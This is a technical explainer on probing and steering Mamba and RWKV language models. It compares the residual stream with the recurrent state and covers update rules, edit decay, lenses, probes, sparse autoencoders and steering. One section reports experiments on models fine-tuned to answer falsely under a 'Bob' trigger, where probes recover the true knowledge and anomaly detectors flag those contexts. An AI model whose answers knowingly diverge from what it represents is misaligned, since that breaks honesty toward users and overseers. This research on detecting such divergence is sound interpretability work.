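# Probing and steering Mamba and RWKV: the residual stream or the recurrent state

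## The two places where a recurrent language model keeps information

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Mamba 2.8B, which many of the experiments below use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To produce text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

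Most language models in use today are transformers. A transformer stores a record of every token it has processed in a key-value cache, which grows with the text, and its attention layers compare each new token with all the stored ones. Recurrent language models instead keep a fixed-size array of numbers, update it at each token, and have almost no other record of the earlier text. The two best-known families are Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) and RWKV (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023). Gu and Dao treat sequence modelling as a problem of compression. In their account, attention is effective but uses a lot of compute and memory because it doesn't compress the context, while a recurrent model needs less of both but performs only as well as its summary of the context allows.

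Some large models combine recurrent layers with attention. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites hybrids from NVIDIA, the Kimi team and Tencent, among others.

A recurrent model carries information in its residual stream and its recurrent state. The residual stream is a vector for the current token that passes up through the layers. The recurrent state is a fixed-size memory that each layer passes from token to token. Researchers built most of their tools for inspecting and steering language models around the residual stream of transformers. Recurrent models also have a residual stream, so the tools carry over to it with little change. Whether to apply them to the state instead depends on how the stream and the state interact.

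### The residual stream

The model first looks up the token in an embedding table, which gives a vector of $d$ numbers. In both Mamba 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B, $d$ is 2,560. A stack of layers, 64 in both models, then revises the vector. Each layer computes an output and adds it to what it received:

$$h^{(\ell+1)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + F_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}_t,\ \text{memory of layer } \ell\big)$$

Here $t$ counts tokens and $\ell$ counts layers. *StateX* (2025) writes Mamba-2 this way, as a plain stack of blocks whose outputs are added to their inputs. RWKV makes two such additions per layer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes the RWKV layer as a "time mix" module, which holds the recurrent state, followed by a "channel mix" module, which resembles a transformer's feed-forward part.

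After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Mamba-2 uses the same weights for the embedding and the unembedding (*Stuffed Mamba*, 2024).

Once the model has finished with a token, it discards that token's residual vectors. Nothing in the architecture hands them to the next token.

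### The recurrent state

The recurrent state carries over from one token to the next. In a grid with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top, each token's residual vector moves up one column and stops at the top. Each layer's state moves along its own row, from the first token to the last.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the residual stream as local to a token and the recurrent state as a compression of everything before that token. The residual stream is local only in that the model computes a new vector for each token. The vector at the hundredth token can still contain a lot of information about the first, because each layer reads from its state and adds the result to the vector.

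Most of the architectures below share one scheme for updating the state and using it. From the current residual vector a layer computes three smaller vectors: a value $v_t$ (the content to store), a key $k_t$ (the address to store it under) and a query $q_t$ (the address to look up). The state $S_t$ is a matrix with a row for each value channel and a column for each key channel. With column vectors throughout, the simplest version is

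$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

The outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ writes to the state, and the product $S_t q_t$ reads from it. Suppose the state is empty and a token writes $v = (3, 1)$ under the key $k = (1, 0)$. A read scales this value by the dot product of key and query, so a later query of $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ returns zeros, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ returns $(1.8, 0.6)$. Now let a second token write $(0, 5)$ under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The query $(1, 0)$ then returns $(3, 4)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, because the two keys overlap and the read adds 0.6 times the second value. Such interference is normal in this kind of memory, since long contexts "force many associations to share the same finite space" (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026, *Gated DeltaNet-2*).

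The simplest version also never removes anything. Each architecture in the table has its own remedy, which determines how long an experimenter's edit lasts.

| Architecture | State update | What fraction of the old state survives one token |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | $S_t = S_{t-1} \odot \exp(\Delta_t \mathbf{1}^\top \odot A) + (\Delta_t \odot v_t)\, k_t^\top$ | a separate fraction for each entry, dependent on the token |
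| Mamba-2, one head | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | one number for the whole head, dependent on the token |
| RWKV-4 | $s_t = e^{-w} \odot s_{t-1} + e^{k_t} \odot v_t$ and $s'_t = e^{-w} \odot s'_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$ | a constant for each channel |
| RWKV-5, one head | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + v_t k_t^\top$ | a constant for each key channel |
| RWKV-6, one head | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + v_t k_t^\top$ | one number for each key channel, dependent on the token |
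| RWKV-7, one head | $S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top\big) + v_t \tilde k_t^\top$ | as in RWKV-6, minus what lies along the removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ |
| Gated DeltaNet, one head | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | one number for the whole head, minus what lies along the key $k_t$ |

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In every row with a matrix state, the read is $S_t q_t$, ignoring normalisation and the extra terms some models add for the current token. Mamba papers write $x$, $B$ and $C$ for the value, key and query; RWKV papers call the query the receptance, $r$.

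**Mamba.** The step size $\Delta_t$ is Mamba's gate. The entries of $A$ are negative numbers that the model learns in training and that stay the same for every token, so a large $\Delta_t$ makes $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ small and wipes out old content, and the same large $\Delta_t$ scales up the new write. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case (one state number per channel, $A = -1$, key equal to 1) the rule reduces to

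$$s_t = (1 - g_t)\, s_{t-1} + g_t x_t ,$$

with $g_t$ a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. A gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old content and admits 1% of the new. Their paper derives the write from a more elaborate formula; the simpler one in the table is the form that Lahoti and colleagues give for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the decay for Mamba-2. They split the value channels into groups called heads and gave each head a single retention factor, $\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$, instead of a separate one for every entry. They concede that this makes the model slightly less expressive, but it lets training run on the matrix-multiplication units of modern chips, which makes much larger states practical.

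RWKV version 4 accumulates a weighted sum of past values in the vector $s_t$ and the sum of the weights in the vector $s'_t$. The layer computes their ratio, a weighted average of past values in which older tokens count for less because their weights decay. *Eagle and Finch* (2024), the paper on versions 5 and 6, replaced the vectors with matrices, which later versions also use. Version 6 also made the decay depend on the token.

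Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, object that decay fades everything in a channel and cannot remove just the content stored under one key. Version 7 therefore adopts the delta rule, which is easier to follow in Gated DeltaNet, another model that uses it.

**The delta rule.** *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet as a cross between Mamba-2's decay and an older model, DeltaNet. Write $\bar S = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$ for the state after decay. The update then rearranges to

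$$S_t = \bar S + \beta_t \big(v_t - \bar S k_t\big)\, k_t^\top .$$

The layer looks up what the state already holds under the key $k_t$, subtracts that from the new value and writes the difference. If $k_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, a later query with the same key returns exactly $v_t$. If $\beta_t = 0$, the layer writes nothing. RWKV-7 generalises this rule by letting the key that removes old content, $\hat\kappa_t$, differ from the key that stores new content, $\tilde k_t$, and by making the removal strength, $a_t$, a vector with one component per key channel.

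Mamba-3, used in some of the later experiments, still uses decay and plain writes. Lahoti and colleagues add a term that writes the previous token's input again alongside the current token's, and they let the state rotate as well as shrink from token to token.

### Small memories beside the state

Some information also passes from token to token outside the state. Before a Mamba layer updates its state, a short convolution blends the layer's input at the current token with its inputs at the previous three tokens, separately in each channel. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) calls this a local memory. In Mamba-2, the convolution acts on the value, key and query. RWKV uses a simpler method called token shift, which mixes each channel's input at the current token with its input at the previous token in learned proportions.

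These memories are small but not always negligible. The model code in *Mamba2-7B / modeling_mamba2.py* stores them in a separate array from the recurrent state. Per layer, that array holds 4 × (5,120 + 256) = 21,504 numbers in Mamba-2 2.7B, about 3% of the state's size, and 4 × 5,120 = 20,480 in Mamba 2.8B, a quarter of the state's size. One convolution reaches back three tokens, so a stack of 64 could in principle relay information from 192 tokens earlier without using the recurrent state.

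How much a language model gains from them is less clear. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares small Gated DeltaNet models trained with and without the convolution. Removing it raised the loss on held-out web text by a small but consistent amount, from 4.336 to 4.368 early in training and from 3.929 to 3.942 at the last point measured. However, the models without a convolution were trained that way. A model trained with one may depend on it, and an experimenter who replaces only the recurrent state leaves some information about the last three tokens in the convolution's array.

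### How large each one is

Both Mamba models double the width inside a layer, from 2,560 to 5,120 channels. Mamba-1 has 16 state numbers per channel. Mamba-2 groups the channels into 80 heads of 64 and has 128 state numbers per channel; *SpecMamba* (2025) lists the same dimensions, 80 × 64 × 128, for the 2.7B model. The 8B row below follows the settings in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). The RWKV-7 row is calculated for a layer of the same width as the two smaller Mamba models, with the 64 × 64 matrix per head that Peng and colleagues use.

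| Model | Residual numbers per token | State numbers per layer | Ratio | State numbers, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | 2,560 | 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 | 32 | 5.2 million |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 2,560 | 5,120 × 128 = 655,360 | 256 | 41.9 million |
| Mamba-2 8B | 4,096 | 8,192 × 128 = 1,048,576 | 256 | 58.7 million |
| RWKV-7, width 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,560 × 64 = 163,840 | 64 | depends on depth |

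RWKV-4 is the exception, with two vectors per layer and so a state only a few times the size of the residual vector.

A layer's recurrent state is far larger than any one residual vector. When people call this state "compressed", the comparison is with the whole preceding text. After 1,000 tokens, 2.56 million residual numbers have passed into any given layer. A layer's state is 3% of that size in Mamba 2.8B and 26% in Mamba-2 2.7B. The state is the larger of the two until the text reaches 32 tokens in Mamba and 256 in Mamba-2. Many interpretability experiments use prompts shorter than 256 tokens. Wang and Reid, for instance, fitted their lenses on passages cut to 128 tokens. At that length, a Mamba-2 layer's state has twice as many numbers as all the residual vectors that went into the layer.

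The size of a state does not measure how much information it holds, though. Peng and colleagues trained a two-layer RWKV-7 with 8,192 state numbers in total to recall 256 key-value pairs from its context. It recalled 72.93% of them correctly, and they estimate from this result that it stored about 0.55 bits of information per state number. Designs also differ in how efficiently they use their state. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, a version of Mamba-3 with a state size of 64 predicted text as well as Mamba-2 did with 128.

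Each token can also write only a limited set of patterns to the state. In Mamba-2 2.7B, all heads in a layer share one key, so 5,120 value numbers (with the step sizes multiplied in) and 128 key numbers determine what a token writes to all 655,360 entries. The 8B model has eight keys per layer, which loosens the constraint slightly. Adding an arbitrary array to the state can therefore easily produce a pattern that no single token could have written.

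### How each one feeds the other

One pass through a Mamba-2 layer shows the traffic in both directions. At token $t$:

1. The layer normalises the incoming residual vector and, by linear projection, computes from it a value, a key, a query, a step size for each head and a vector of output gates.
2. The short convolution blends value, key and query with those of the three preceding tokens.
3. The step size fixes the retention factor $\alpha_t$. The layer shrinks the old state by that factor and adds the new write.
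4. The query reads the updated state, and the layer adds a direct contribution from the current input that bypasses the state.
5. The output gates scale the result. A last projection brings it back to 2,560 numbers, and the layer adds these to the residual stream.

The residual vector determines what the layer forgets, what it stores and what it retrieves from its state. The layer then adds the retrieved content to the residual vector for the layers above to use. RWKV-7 works the same way, except that it uses a token shift instead of the convolution, normalises the result of the read, and includes a "bonus" term that lets the current token affect the output without first passing through the state.

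The layer computes its gates, keys and queries from the residual vector and the convolution, not from its own previous state. In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Removing this dependence makes the recurrence linear and lets training run in parallel. It also makes edits to the state unusually easy to analyse.

If an experimenter changes the residual vector at one token, every layer above computes different writes from it, so the change enters their states and persists after that token. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues expected that steering the residual stream would work in recurrent models even with the state left alone. A change to the state has no effect on the residual stream until a query reads it. Wang and Reid separately measure the change's influence through the layer's output at the current token and through the same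 layer's later states. An edit between the update and the read affects the current token's prediction, whereas an edit after the read can only affect later predictions.

### What becomes of a one-off change to the state

Suppose an experimenter adds an array $\delta$ to the state of layer $\ell$ just after token $s$, and then feeds the model the same tokens as in an unedited run. How much of $\delta$ is left at a later token $t$?

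Everything that enters layer $\ell$ comes from the tokens themselves and from the layers below. None of it depends on the state of layer $\ell$. The gates, keys, values and queries of that layer are therefore identical in the two runs. Write the update of any of the matrix-state architectures as $S_t = S_{t-1} G_t + (\text{write})_t$, where $G_t$ is the transition matrix, the factor that multiplies the old state in the table above. Subtract the unedited run from the edited one, and the writes cancel:

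$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} G_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_t = \delta\, G_{s+1} G_{s+2} \cdots G_t .$$

The difference in the read is $\delta_t q_t$. The same argument applies to Mamba-1, where the products are entry by entry, and to RWKV-4, where they are channel by channel. The result is exact for edits of any size, so doubling $\delta$ doubles $\delta_t$.

In Mamba-2, the fraction of a change to the state that remains is the product of the retention factors for the tokens that follow. With a constant retention of 0.99 per token, half of the change is gone after 69 tokens and 37% remains after 100. At 0.9, the half-life is under seven tokens and only 12% remains after 20. At 0.999, 90% remains after 100. Real retention factors vary from token to token, and one token with a very large step size can clear a head's state at once. Gu and Dao consider this reset useful because it lets the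 model drop irrelevant history, but it also erases any edit made to that state.

Each channel in Mamba-1 has many decay rates. By default, the 16 entries of $A$ for each channel start training at −1, −2 and so on to −16. With a step size of 0.01, the slowest entry would initially keep 82% of a change after 20 tokens, and the fastest would keep 4%. Training changes these values, but the rates within a channel still differ, so an edit spread evenly over the state becomes uneven as it fades.

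In Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whether an edit to the state survives depends on the keys of later tokens as well as on decay. Suppose an edit is stored under a key $p$ of length 1. Ignoring decay, a Gated DeltaNet token with $\beta_t = 1$ erases the edit if $k_t = p$, leaves it unchanged if $k_t$ is perpendicular to $p$, and keeps 87% of its length if their dot product is 0.5. The edit can therefore last a long time and then vanish at a single token whose key matches $p$. RWKV-7 also keeps each decay factor $w_t$ between about 0.545 and 1. At the lower end, decay alone would leave 5% of an edit after five tokens.

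The model's own writes obey the same rule, since the state is nothing but a sum of past writes that later transitions have reduced. In Mamba-2, the write from token $i$ contributes

$$\big(\alpha_{i+1}\alpha_{i+2}\cdots\alpha_t\big)\,(k_i \cdot q_t)\,\Delta_i v_i$$

to the read at token $t$. Hatamizadeh and colleagues express the decay as a ratio of cumulative products, and Dao and Gu use the same products to show that the layer is equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax. Carrying this contribution on through the output projection and the unembedding leads to a formula for its effect on a word's logit, which belongs with the sparse autoencoders that use it. The middle factor deserves attention already. A change can survive almost intact and have no effect on the output because no later query points at its key.

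The rule describes only the edited layer. The altered read changes the residual stream above it, which nonlinearly changes the gates, writes and reads of every higher layer. A higher layer may copy the content of the edit into its own state, where it decays at a different rate, so the model's behaviour can still differ long after the original change has faded. The rule also assumes fixed tokens, and this assumption fails when the model generates its own text. Once the edit leads to a different token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack and changes the edited layer's gates too. The discussion of steering covers experiments that add a direction at every token instead of once, where the changes accumulate as well as decay.

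### Five tools

A **probe** is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal numbers. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though this doesn't show that the model uses it. A linear probe on a residual vector of Mamba-2 2.7B has 2,560 weights, while one on a full layer state has 655,360, so with a few thousand training examples the larger probe can fit chance patterns in the data much more easily.

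A **lens** turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of vocabulary words. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly, $\mathrm{Norm}(h)\,W_U$. The tuned lens first passes $h$ through a linear map with an offset, trained separately for each layer so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. Neither method works directly on a recurrent state, because the state has the wrong shape and its coordinates have no direct link to the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid adapted to the state, avoids this problem by averaging the derivatives of the final residual vectors with respect to the activation.

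A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to interpret each direction from the texts that activate it. The recurrent state's size is an obstacle. The state of one Mamba-2 layer holds 655,360 numbers, so a dictionary with only that many directions would need 655,360 × 655,360 weights, or about 430 billion, while the whole model has 2.7 billion.

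A **steering vector** is a direction that an experimenter adds to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. Experimenters commonly take the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour, subtract the mean over examples that show the opposite, and multiply the difference by a chosen strength. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state and called the result "state steering".

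To patch a model, an experimenter runs it on two different texts and replaces an activation in the first run with the corresponding activation from the second. If the first run's output moves towards the second's, the output depends on information in that activation. A residual-stream patch replaces the activation for one token at one layer. A state patch replaces a layer's whole summary of the first text with its summary of the second, and the experimenter has to decide whether to also replace the convolution memory (in Mamba) or the token-shift memory (in RWKV).

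## Reading the residual stream with lenses and probes made for transformers

The logit lens and the tuned lens require only a residual stream to which each layer adds its output, so both work on Mamba and RWKV without changes. A linear probe can be trained on any set of labeled vectors.

### From a layer's vector to a prediction

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, treat a stack of layers as a process that revises a guess about the next token step by step. If one applies the layer update repeatedly, from layer $\ell$ up to the last layer $L$, the model's logits become

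$$\text{logits}_t = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[\,h^{(\ell)}_t + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L} F_j\Big]\, W_U ,$$

where $F_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the sum to zero, which leaves $\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{Norm}[h]\, W_U$.

In a recurrent model $F_j$ also depends on the layer's state, but this doesn't affect the logit lens, which discards $F_j$. Paulo and colleagues consider only one architectural feature necessary, which is that the model normalises the input to each layer but not the residual vector itself. Mamba and RWKV both do this, as do almost all recent transformers.

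Zero is a crude substitute for everything the later layers would have added. If they add roughly the same vector to every token, leaving it out distorts every prediction. Layers at different depths may also represent the same feature along different directions. The tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ correct for both problems:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell) .$$

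$A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix. The model stays frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's final prediction and the lens's. Because the target is the model's own prediction, not the actual next word, training doesn't reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does. For Mamba 2.8B, the matrix and offset for one layer have 6.6 million parameters. A new unembedding for each layer would need about 20 times as many.

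The corrections matter even in transformers. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others in GPT-Neo 2.7B. At most depths, its average prediction differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

### What the lenses found in Mamba and RWKV

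Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba 790M, 1.4B and 2.8B and for RWKV-4 3B. They used held-out text from the Pile, the dataset all four models were trained on, and scored each layer's predictions by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. The residual vectors of these models therefore approach the final prediction gradually, although each layer also draws on a recurrent state that the lens does not take as input.

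The conference version of *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) compares Mamba 1.4B with RWKV 1.5B and the transformer Pythia 1.4B. Under the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV had similar perplexities in the later layers, but Mamba's was far higher in the early ones. Paulo et al. attribute this to the Mamba models' tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Before the first layer, the residual vector is just the embedding $e_x$ of the input token $x$. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens then gives token $y$ the score $e_x \cdot e_y$, which is usually highest when $y = x$. The lens therefore returns the input token, which is rarely a good guess for the next one, until the layers have overwritten enough of its embedding.

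Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-2 also ties them, yet the logit lens seldom returns the input token from its early layers. Mamba's tuned lens also had a higher perplexity than RWKV-4's and Pythia's at the same relative depth, at every model size. Paulo and colleagues hypothesize that tying causes this too. But the tuned lens's learned matrix could in principle map an input token's embedding to the words that tend to follow it, so the hypothesis needs a test on a Mamba model with separate matrices.

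Both lenses can also miss content that the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The tuned lens is especially prone to this because it is trained only to help predict the next token. If a vector contains a person's name that the model will need twenty tokens later, this training does little to make the lens reveal it.

### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

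A probe can look for a chosen property instead, such as whether a statement is true. But a model's answers usually match the knowledge it encodes, so a probe that seems to detect truth may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two by fine-tuning transformers to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it mentions "Bob". For example, Bob's rule counts a city as being in the Northern hemisphere only if it lies east of Greenwich, so the model should say no when asked whether Bob thinks Chicago is in the Northern hemisphere.

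Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B and on BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size also trained on the SlimPajama dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of eleven tasks. They left out the original study's twelfth task, on city populations, whose easy examples all have the answer "true".

The table lists the tasks, and its last three columns give scores on hard questions in Bob's contexts. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe is the difference-in-means probe, the best of those tested on Mamba.

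| Task | True answer | Rule for "Bob" | Mamba's own answers | Probe on Mamba | Probe on BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is the city its region's capital? | Is it the region's largest city? | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the north? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it occur in the accompanying passage? | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
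| Sentiment | Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Authors | Did this person write the book? | Is the author's first name right? | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Addition | Is the sum right? | Is it the true sum with its first digit raised by one? | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
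| Subtraction | Is the difference right? | As for addition | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | Is the product right? | As for addition | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Modular addition | Is the sum right modulo 113? | As for addition | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Squaring | Is the square right? | As for addition | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All the probes were linear and took the residual vector at one layer as input. Three of the seven methods read it at the last token of the prompt. The other four used contrast pairs, which means running the prompt twice, once with each possible answer appended, and reading the vectors at the answer token. The next table gives the average score over the eleven tasks for probes trained on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested on hard ones in Bob's. For each task, "easy" means the easiest quarter of the questions and "hard" means the hardest quarter.

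| Method | How it finds a direction | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | fits weights that best predict the labels | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | subtracts the mean vector of false examples from that of true ones | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | uses the class means and adjusts for the covariance of the data | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | as above, on the two vectors joined end to end | 0.76 | 0.71 |
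| Difference in means on contrast pairs | as above, on the two vectors joined end to end | not reported | not reported |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | without labels, seeks probabilities for a statement and its negation that sum to 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) | without labels, takes the main axis of variation in the differences within pairs | 0.71 | 0.68 |

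The study's summary table lists 0.52 for BTLM's logistic regression on contrast pairs, but the per-task scores average 0.71. The score for squaring, the last task in the row, is also 0.52, so the table's figure looks like a copying error. CCS and CRC still need a few labels, because the axis they find doesn't determine which end means "true". When trained on examples from all contexts instead of Alice's easy ones, CCS fell to 0.54 in both models, and CRC fell to 0.69 in Mamba and 0.66 in BTLM.

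The choice of layer also affects the result. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on late layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the truth. They therefore use the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the kind of data the probe was trained on. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first layer that scores at least 0.88. Paulo and colleagues adopted this rule.

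The averages support the claim that a residual probe can recover correct information from Mamba when the model's answers are false, but some tasks are much better evidence than others. Capitals is weak evidence because the model's own answers scored 0.91 in both contexts, so a probe that only tracked the output would also have scored well. Mallen and colleagues had already noted that Bob's rule for capitals was hard for their models to learn. The tasks on authors, addition and subtraction are stronger evidence because the model's answers in Bob's contexts scored 0.21 to 0.31, well below chance, while the probe scored 0.68 to 0.82. In another test, Paulo and colleagues scored probes only on questions where Alice's and Bob's labels differ, and the probes trained on Alice's contexts still favored Alice's labels.

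On modular addition and squaring, every probe stayed near chance in both models. Mamba may be poor at modular addition, since it scored only 0.59 on the hard questions even in Alice's contexts. But it scored 0.77 on the hard squaring questions in those contexts, so it could do that task at least some of the time. The probes may have failed because of the change from easy to hard questions, the change from Alice's contexts to Bob's, or the choice of layer, and the published scores don't show which.

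With difference-in-means probes, Mamba averages 0.78 and the transformer 0.75, but most of that gap comes from one task, SciQ. Without SciQ, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. The comparison covers only one model of each kind and the tables have no error bars, so it doesn't show that recurrent models are easier to probe.

An anomaly detector meant to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM. For each question, it combined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector $x$ and computed the distance $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for Alice's easy questions. Depending on the probe, it scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

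None of this tested whether the recurrent state holds more than the residual stream. All seven probes took only residual vectors as input, even though the same study added steering vectors to the state. Paulo and colleagues leave extracting knowledge from the state to future work. The test also favoured the residual stream, because the probes read it just as the model was about to answer or had just received an answer, when the relevant information is likely to be in the current vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists transfer beyond transformers among the open problems.

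### What one token's vector can leave out

The state of layer $\ell$ after token $t$ is a function of all the residual vectors that have entered the layer:

$$S^{(\ell)}_t = f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}_1, h^{(\ell)}_2, \dots, h^{(\ell)}_t\big) .$$

Anyone who had saved all these vectors could recompute the state exactly, so the state contains no information beyond what is in the residual stream taken over all tokens. But a probe normally receives only $h^{(\ell)}_t$, which contains the current token plus whatever the layers below have just computed, including what they have read from their own states. Each read extracts only some of the information in a state. In Mamba-2 2.7B, one token's read reduces a layer's 655,360 state numbers to 5,120, which the output projection then reduces to 2,560.

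Suppose a model reads "Anna left the key in the blue drawer. Then she walked to the station and", and one head has stored the colour under a key vector perpendicular to its query at "and". The read then returns none of the colour. If no other head supplies it, no probe on the residual vector at "and" can recover it. If the text continues "came home. The drawer with the key is" and the head's query at "is" matches that key vector, the read returns the colour, less whatever decay has removed, and the same kind of probe can succeed.

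The colour was missing from the vector at "and" but was still present elsewhere in the model. A failed probe on one vector therefore cannot establish that the model lacks a piece of information. The information would have to be missing from the current residual vectors and from the memories of all layers, including both the states and the small convolution or token-shift memories.

Letting the model continue the text gives a partial check. If a purely recurrent model then names a drawer colour that it could not have guessed, its memories must have held the colour at "and", because nothing else passes from one token to the next. A wrong answer is less conclusive, because the model may have lost the colour before or after "and", or may still hold it under a key that no later query matches. Probing the residual vectors at every token helps find when the model retrieves the colour, but still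 misses the colour whenever it stays in memory unread.

Wang and Reid observed something like this in Mamba-2. They prompted the model for the country across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, without mentioning Seattle. At the end of "Needle", lenses on both the state and the residual stream recovered "Seattle". While the model read "its northern border", the word fell out of the residual lens's top 100 at every layer but still ranked first in one layer's state. At the last token, it ranked first in the residual stream again. The low rank in between doesn't prove that the residual stream contained no information about Seattle, because a lens shows only what it can translate into vocabulary words. A probe trained to detect the city might have found it.

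The reverse also occurs. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100. The model still gave the correct month number, 5. If a model can work out the month from "emerald" when needed, it doesn't have to store "May" in advance, and the current token's vector may be the better place to look.

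## Training probes on the recurrent state

A linear probe on one head's state is an array of weights $W$ with the same shape as the state. The probe multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Since the state is a sum of decayed writes, the probe's score in Mamba-2 is a sum over all the tokens so far:

$$\langle W, S_t\rangle = \sum_{i\le t} (\alpha_{i+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,\Delta_i\; v_i^\top W k_i .$$

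If $W$ is an outer product $u q^\top$, the score equals $u^\top S_t q$, so the probe reads the state with the query $q$ and weights the result by $u$. The model computes a new query at every token, but the probe must use the same $W$ for every text. A linear probe may therefore be unable to read content that the model can look up by name.

### Which state, and in what shape

A probe can use the state from before or after the current token's write. The layer's query reads the updated state $S_t$, so $S_t is the state to probe for information the current output could use. But a probe for the current word on $S_t$ may detect only the write from that word. To test memory, the experimenter should probe $S_{t-1}$ or the state some tokens later.

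Fast GPU code for Mamba-2 doesn't expose the state at each token. In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) instead recorded the inputs to the recurrence and recomputed the states from them. The results matched the model's own cached state to within a relative error of about two parts in a million.

Their results also help in choosing which layer to probe. They cut one layer's state from 128 key dimensions to 8, left the other 23 layers unchanged, and asked the 130M model to recall a five-digit number from a 512-token text. The share of numbers recalled fell by 0.67 when they cut layer 4, by 0.45 for layer 14 and by 0.34 for layer 10, but by no more than 0.05 for any other layer. A probe for this kind of content could therefore easily fail on most layers, even when the model recalls the number. Heads in the same layer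 had much more similar spectra than heads in different layers, so it makes sense to sweep layers before heads, although heads with similar spectra may hold different content.

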